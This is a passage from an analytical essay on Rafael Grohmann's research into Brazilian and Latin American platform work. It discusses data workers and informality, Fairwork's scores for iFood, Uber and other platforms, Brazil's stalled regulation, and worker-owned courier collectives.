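The survey also suggests that Grohmann's studies make mutual help look more common than it is. Only 22 percent of the Microworkers respondents took part in online discussion groups, and most of those did so passively. Grohmann and Araújo recruited partly through such groups, and Moreschi and his colleagues drew their whole sample from one. Appen workers may well be more sociable than Microworkers users, but recruiting through support groups still mostly reaches workers who have support.

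The results on informality fit viração quite well. Half of the respondents had held at least two informal jobs during their lives, and more than two thirds had held at least three formal ones. Many had moved back and forth between formal and informal work, as Grohmann would expect. But the same figures count against a stronger claim in the click-farm study, that platforms can't have made such workers' jobs precarious because the workers were already living precariously. People who had held three formal jobs had some security to lose.

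The pattern is less clear outside Brazil. Tubaro and her colleagues also surveyed 220 Argentinians, most of them men, who often used data work to earn dollars and protect their savings from inflation. Among 214 Venezuelans, three quarters relied on it as their main income after the economy collapsed. Informality matters in both countries, but currency crises explain much of the appeal of data work. In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) similarly contrast Venezuela, where AI companies draw on the hardship of nearly the whole country, with Brazil, where they draw on that of a disadvantaged group.

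### New exploitation or old informality

The central question is whether platforms have created a new form of exploitation or taken control of existing informal work. Much of the work resembles older informal work, with women fitting piecework around housework, reselling goods to neighbours and strangers, and haggling over a few centavos. Other features are harder to find in the older informal economy. A click farm can cut everyone's pay on the same day, and workers blocked by Instagram can lose their earnings from a different company. Among Microworkers respondents who had had work rejected, 67.6 percent said they had received no explanation.

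In their study of Brazil and Colombia, Grohmann and his colleagues describe platform work as joining "the old informality and new market practices and infrastructures". This view is sensible but difficult to disprove, because almost any finding could count as an "update". The evidence so far supports a more specific claim, that informality helps to explain who accepts this work and why, while the platforms' own rules explain how workers lose pay they thought they had earned.

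Researchers could get better evidence by finding out what people were doing just before they joined. If most came from informal jobs, Grohmann's case would be stronger, but if people were steadily leaving formal jobs, that would suggest platforms were spreading insecurity. Intercept Brasil interviewed one woman, Lílian, who left a formal job to look after her young daughter and then found Appen through TikTok, but one case isn't enough to show which pattern is more common. Researchers could also compare data workers' pay, hours and control over the job with those of similar people in offline informal work. And they could study the same platform in countries with little informal work. If workers there faced the same unexplained rejections, the platform would be the more likely cause.

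In *Labor-atories of Digital Economies*, Grohmann writes that researchers still don't clearly understand how Latin American data workers fit into global AI production, and he wants them to work with investigative journalists to trace the connections. He cites a Brazilian reporter's discovery in 2021 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had outsourced transcription to a company in Pakistan, which subcontracted it to Brazilians for $0.70 an hour.

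## Platform ratings, regulation and worker ownership

Grohmann has worked on three remedies for the conditions he describes: rating platforms publicly, regulating them, and helping workers own or govern technology themselves. Supporters of ratings or laws think outside pressure can make companies like iFood and Uber treat their workers better, while supporters of worker ownership doubt that it can, or at least that it can do enough. All three remedies have run into problems in Brazil.

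### How Fairwork scores a platform

Fairwork's researchers score a platform on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each principle carries two points, and a platform can earn the second only if it has the first, so the top score is ten. The first point for pay, for example, requires that workers earn at least the minimum wage after costs such as fuel, with time spent waiting for jobs counted as working time. The second requires a living wage.

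The researchers read contracts and public documents, ask managers for evidence and interview workers. In the first Brazilian round, they interviewed five to ten workers per platform. The national team proposes scores, and Fairwork reviewers from other countries score the same evidence independently. The company can then send more evidence before Fairwork publishes the result. A platform gets a zero when the researchers can't confirm that it met a standard, so a zero doesn't prove that the platform fell short.

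The first Brazilian report, which Fairwork published in March 2022, gave iFood, the country's largest food delivery platform, 2 out of 10. iFood got nothing for pay because it couldn't show that all its couriers earned the minimum wage of R$5.50 an hour after costs. It also got nothing for conditions, because its plan for rest stops at petrol stations was at an early stage and couriers had trouble getting protective equipment. It earned one of the two points for contracts because it had an illustrated version of its terms that workers could follow. It missed the other because the contract excluded its liability for working conditions and made couriers bring any claim in São Paulo, wherever they lived. It scored zero for management. Couriers said the company had blocked their accounts and left them no way to appeal, and one complained of having spoken "to a machine, not to a person". iFood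 earned its second point overall for representation, because it had set up a Riders' Forum where couriers' organisers could talk to the company.

The new contract and the forum are also the best argument for public scoring. iFood made both changes while dealing with the researchers, without waiting for a court to decide whether couriers were employees. 99, a ride-hailing company owned by China's Didi, publicly guaranteed that its drivers earned at least the minimum wage after costs. Fairwork was not solely responsible for the changes, since iFood met organisers after large strikes. In Agência Brasil's *Online platforms fail test on decent work in Brazil*, Grohmann welcomed the forum and hoped that iFood would open it to as many organisers as possible.

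### Three rounds of scores

Fairwork (2023) and Fairwork (2025) each rated ten platforms. A dash means that a platform was not in that round.

| Platform | March 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFood | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 99 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Uber | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rappi | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GetNinjas | 0 | 0 | – |
| Uber Eats | 0 | – | – |
| AppJusto | – | 3 | – |
| Parafuzo | – | 1 | 0 |
| Americanas Entrega Flash, Lalamove, Loggi | – | 0 each | 0 each |
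| InDrive | – | – | 1 |
| Superprof | – | – | 1 |

Companies made more changes in the second round. iFood dropped the clause requiring every dispute to be handled in São Paulo. Parafuzo, a cleaning platform, began giving workers free accident insurance. AppJusto, a small delivery start-up in São Paulo, published data on pay and costs and received the highest score, three points. Domestic work platforms in Colombia and Ecuador had by then scored above five, so higher scores are possible for Latin American companies.

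Fairwork rated iFood, 99, Uber and Rappi in all three rounds. Their combined score fell from five points in the first to two in the second and none in the third, but these totals are a poor guide to whether conditions got worse, because Fairwork also raised its standards. In the first round, a platform could earn a point for representation with a documented way for workers to be heard. By 2023 it also needed a written commitment to recognise and negotiate with a union or similar body, and iFood lost its point.

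Bruno, an iFood courier in Rio de Janeiro who belongs to a workers' association, told the researchers for the 2025 report that the company still meets with such associations, but that the meetings bring no improvements and associations often stop going. This is only one courier's account, but iFood had earned a point for this kind of dialogue.

Grohmann's role in Fairwork also changed. Agência Brasil called him its coordinator in Brazil, and an undated Fairwork profile calls him principal investigator. The first two reports both list him as first author, which suggests he had a leading role in them. The 2025 report lists him as a collaborator and names Julice Salvagni, Ricardo Festi, Rodrigo Carelli and Maria Aparecida Bridi as the Brazilian team, so he shouldn't get much of the credit or blame for that round.

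Three companies objected to the 2025 scores. Uber, which says it has never taken part, argued that Fairwork bases its approach on traditional employment and relies on unrepresentative samples. Fairwork replied that qualitative research doesn't aim to generalise. That is a good answer on management, since a few interviews can show that an appeals channel doesn't work, but it is weaker on pay. Parafuzo, which scored zero, said that all its workers earned more than R$15 an hour after costs. Fairwork answered that company data was only one of its sources and that a platform had to meet every part of a standard. Yet InDrive and Superprof got their points for pay largely because the workers interviewed were satisfied with their hourly earnings. Parafuzo could reasonably ask Fairwork to seek earnings data from them too.

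99 objected that nobody had contacted it for an interview. Fairwork listed four messages sent between January and August 2025 and said the company had answered only the last.

Ratings also depend on customers having a choice. In a survey that Fairwork published in 2022, 93 percent of São Paulo residents thought platforms should offer workers fairer conditions. But iFood controls 83 percent of Brazilian meal delivery, so a customer who dislikes its score has few other places to order from.

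### Lula's working group and the law

A law would bind every company, whatever its customers thought. Fairwork's first Brazilian report argues that many platform workers already meet the legal tests for employment, because they work regularly, in person and for pay, under someone else's control. An algorithm can control them much as a supervisor would. But workers have to sue to prove they are employees, and platforms often settle when a case goes to a sympathetic judge, which prevents rulings in workers' favour.

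Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva promised new rules for platform work in his 2022 presidential campaign. In May 2023 his government set up a working group of officials, companies and workers' representatives, with 150 days to produce proposals. According to Rest of World's *Brazil's Politicians, Unions, and Workers Can't Agree*, labour groups insisted on pay for all the time couriers were logged in, while iFood would discuss only the time they spent delivering. The group disbanded in late September. Grohmann told Rest of World that the group had fallen short of what people expected from a government that claimed to defend workers' rights, and that the government had been "unable to advance even on the basic issues".

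He was right about the result, but the couriers' own preferences were an obstacle as well as the government. University of Brasília researchers had asked couriers in the Federal District how they wanted the law to treat them. About 60 percent preferred to be autonomous, and just over 10 percent wanted a formal contract under existing law. The couriers cared more about problems such as blocked accounts than about paid leave. Festi, who helped to lead the survey, said they did want rights but rejected what they understood a formal contract to be. The proposal from the workers' side in the group addressed this with employment for people who work regularly through a platform, autonomy for those who do so occasionally, and flexible hours.

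In March 2024 the government sent Congress a bill that covered only ride-hailing drivers. According to The Brazilian Report (2024), the labour minister, Luiz Marinho, held the delivery platforms "entirely responsible" for the failure of their side of the talks. At the bill's launch, Lula told the negotiators they had created "a new form in the world of work", Brasil de Fato reported. Data Privacy Brasil's *Regulation of platform work* (2024), an early analysis of the bill, drew on interviews with Grohmann and five others, including a government official and the courier Aline Os.

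The bill would have made drivers self-employed, with a minimum hourly rate and social security contributions. Fairwork's 2025 report criticises it for counting only the time between accepting a ride and finishing it, and for allowing 12-hour days. Platforms praised the bill. Most drivers disliked it for different reasons from Fairwork's and turned to a right-wing deputy for a version that would give them more autonomy.

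In July 2025 a replacement bill also covered couriers, but left out the minimum rate and the right to bargain collectively. According to *Lula Government Rejects New App-Work Bill as Congress Sets Up Vote*, from the news aggregator Particle, a later draft offered couriers R$8.50 per short delivery or R$14.74 an hour and set no minimum fare for passenger trips. The government opposed this draft. According to The Brazilian Report, the main findings of a separate government working group's finished report were that platform workers average 44.8 hours a week, over five hours more than the private sector average, and earn less per hour than people doing comparable work off the platforms.

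During 2026 politicians turned to narrower measures. Ribeiro (2026), in *O novo projeto no Congresso que cria previdência complementar para motoristas*, describes a bill that would create supplementary pensions for drivers without making them employees. In September the Senate approved a credit line for app drivers, as Macia (2026) reported in *Senado aprova MP que cria linha de crédito a motoristas de aplicativo*. Credit is a questionable remedy for workers whose debts were the main theme of Fairwork's report a year earlier. Ghirotto and Bandeira (2026), in *Deputados eleitos chegam à Câmara com propostas para regular trabalho por aplicativos*, expected labour protection for drivers and couriers to regain momentum only in 2027, when the newly elected deputies take their seats.

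In 2025 Uruguay passed a law that gives platform workers, whether employees or independent, the right to an explanation of automated decisions. The law leaves open whether workers are employees. Brazil could do the same if it wanted to deal with blocked accounts first, so its delay doesn't show that regulation can't work.

### Platforms that workers own

Grohmann argued for worker ownership in *Beyond Platform Cooperativism* (2022), an essay for the magazine *Interactions*. Platform cooperativism is the idea that workers or users should own platforms as cooperatives and run them democratically. Grohmann supports the idea but thinks the term is too closely tied to New York, where it began. Registering a cooperative in Brazil is expensive for workers, and many in the solidarity economy movement distrust the country's official cooperatives as too close to big business. Many bike couriers have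 therefore formed collectives with no legal status as cooperatives. In *Not just platform, nor cooperatives* (2023), he argues that the Brazilian projects are not necessarily platforms either. He sees them as prototypes that grow out of local communities and their values.

Self-management is what matters to Grohmann. He thinks workers should make the decisions, share responsibility for each other's health, and control the software and data. The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation quotes him as saying that the problem is "not only the apps or software" but who owns the infrastructure and data behind them. The strongest argument for this remedy is that workers who run a platform can ban unexplained account blocking themselves instead of having to persuade a company to stop it.

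Grohmann's most frequent example is Señoritas Courier, a São Paulo collective of women and LGBTQIA+ couriers who are building their own technology. Some trans couriers turned to collectives like this after the dominant platforms rejected their registrations. Pedal Express, in Porto Alegre, divides finance, communication and the search for customers among its members, and delivers food only for vegan and vegetarian restaurants. In *Worker-Owned Platforms* (2022), Grohmann compared how six such groups in Spain, France and Brazil organised work, built technology and used social media.

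Courier collectives may seem too small to compete with iFood, which claims 400,000 active couriers, because restaurants and customers go where the couriers are. Grohmann replies that 63 percent of Brazilian start-ups have five or fewer employees and nobody calls them illegitimate, so it is unfair to dismiss a collective for having three or five workers. Small groups can also cooperate with each other. A small collective can be worthwhile, but its number of workers limits its deliveries more directly than a start-up's staff limits how many customers it can serve, which may be thousands. A collective of five therefore isn't yet an alternative for most of iFood's couriers.

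Worker-owned platforms also face difficulties with money and technology. In Araraquara, in São Paulo state, a drivers' cooperative launched a ride-hailing app in 2021 with support from the city government. Drivers got a share of the profits, but a private company owned the software, which limited the drivers' control over the platform. *Engineering platform cooperativism*, a study of digital tools developed with Brazil's Landless Workers' Movement, discusses a related problem, which is that worker-owned groups need to sell in the market without giving up self-management.

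Grohmann calls these projects laboratories and treats their failures as something to learn from. When a collective closes, its members and researchers can study what happened, and other groups can reuse its software or avoid its mistakes. This is a sensible way to treat people who are trying something new with very little money. It also makes the case for worker ownership hard to refute, because even a failed collective can be counted as a useful lesson. Couriers who gave up other work to join one might want a stricter test, such as whether they earn more per hour than they did on iFood.

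### The Observatory and the intersectional platforms project

Through DigiLabour, Grohmann helped launch the Platform Cooperativism Observatory, which encourages such projects in Brazil by publishing articles and videos, including a documentary about Señoritas Courier. It gives small groups publicity and a way to learn from each other, which matters if they are to grow by cooperating.

Worker-Owned Intersectional Platforms, one of his Toronto projects, involves workers more directly. It is action research, meaning that the people being studied help carry it out. "Intersectional" refers to how class, gender, race and sexuality combine in their working lives. Eight organisations signed the project's report, *Worker-Owned Intersectional Platforms in Brazil and Argentina* (2025), alongside individual authors. The organisations include Señoritas Courier, the technology sector of the Homeless Workers'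 Movement (MTST), the feminist technology collective MariaLab and Argentina's federation of technology cooperatives.

The project has put couriers in touch with people who can write software for them, and has made both groups co-authors of the research. This fits Grohmann's complaint that scholars treat Latin America as a place to collect data. But joint authorship also makes the research less detached, because organisations with a stake in worker ownership are helping to judge how well it works.

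### Who governs AI

Grohmann similarly argues that workers should help decide whether and how employers use AI. His two main examples are Hollywood's screenwriters and the MTST.

Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the agreement that followed, studios can't require a writer to use AI, must disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers, and can't credit AI as an author. The writers won these terms without owning the technology because they had a strong union and a fairly small group of employers who negotiated together. Data workers, whose work Grohmann has studied most closely, have neither, which makes the Hollywood example hard for them to copy.

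The MTST instead built its own tools. Its technology sector created Contrate Quem Luta ("Hire Those Who Struggle"), a virtual assistant that connects customers with members who do building work, cleaning and other services. The movement decides what the assistant is for and who benefits, but the assistant runs through WhatsApp, so it still depends on Meta. Grohmann's other Toronto project, Creative Labour and Critical Futures, extends these questions to creative workers, whose position is closer to that of the screenwriters.

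In "Sovereignty as a service" (2025), Grohmann and Alexandre Costa Barbosa examine dependence on large companies. They object that these companies, by selling local cloud services, redefine digital sovereignty as a product that a government can buy while the supplier keeps control.

A government could reply that local servers offer some legal protection now, while a public cloud would take years and a lot of money to build. That is a reasonable argument for buying the service, but not for calling it sovereignty. Similarly, a courier collective that rents its software may get a better deal than iFood offers, but it can't change the program without the owner's consent.

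### Better companies or workers' own platforms

The main question is whether ratings and law can improve company platforms enough, or whether workers need platforms of their own. AppJusto's score suggests that a company can do better without belonging to its workers. But AppJusto was tiny compared with iFood, and even it got no points for conditions or representation. The largest companies made some real changes, mostly to contracts, insurance and complaint channels. Fairwork found far less evidence of change in pay or in who makes decisions.

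The remedies can also support each other. Under Fairwork's current rules, a platform can earn the second point for representation by giving workers a meaningful role in governing it, so a well-run cooperative has an advantage. Grohmann has also proposed public policies for worker-owned platforms, in a talk that the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Worker-Owned Platforms* summarises. Such policies are probably the most promising way to deal with the problem of size, since a city government can provide customers and money that five couriers couldn't find on their own, although the cooperative would then depend on election results.
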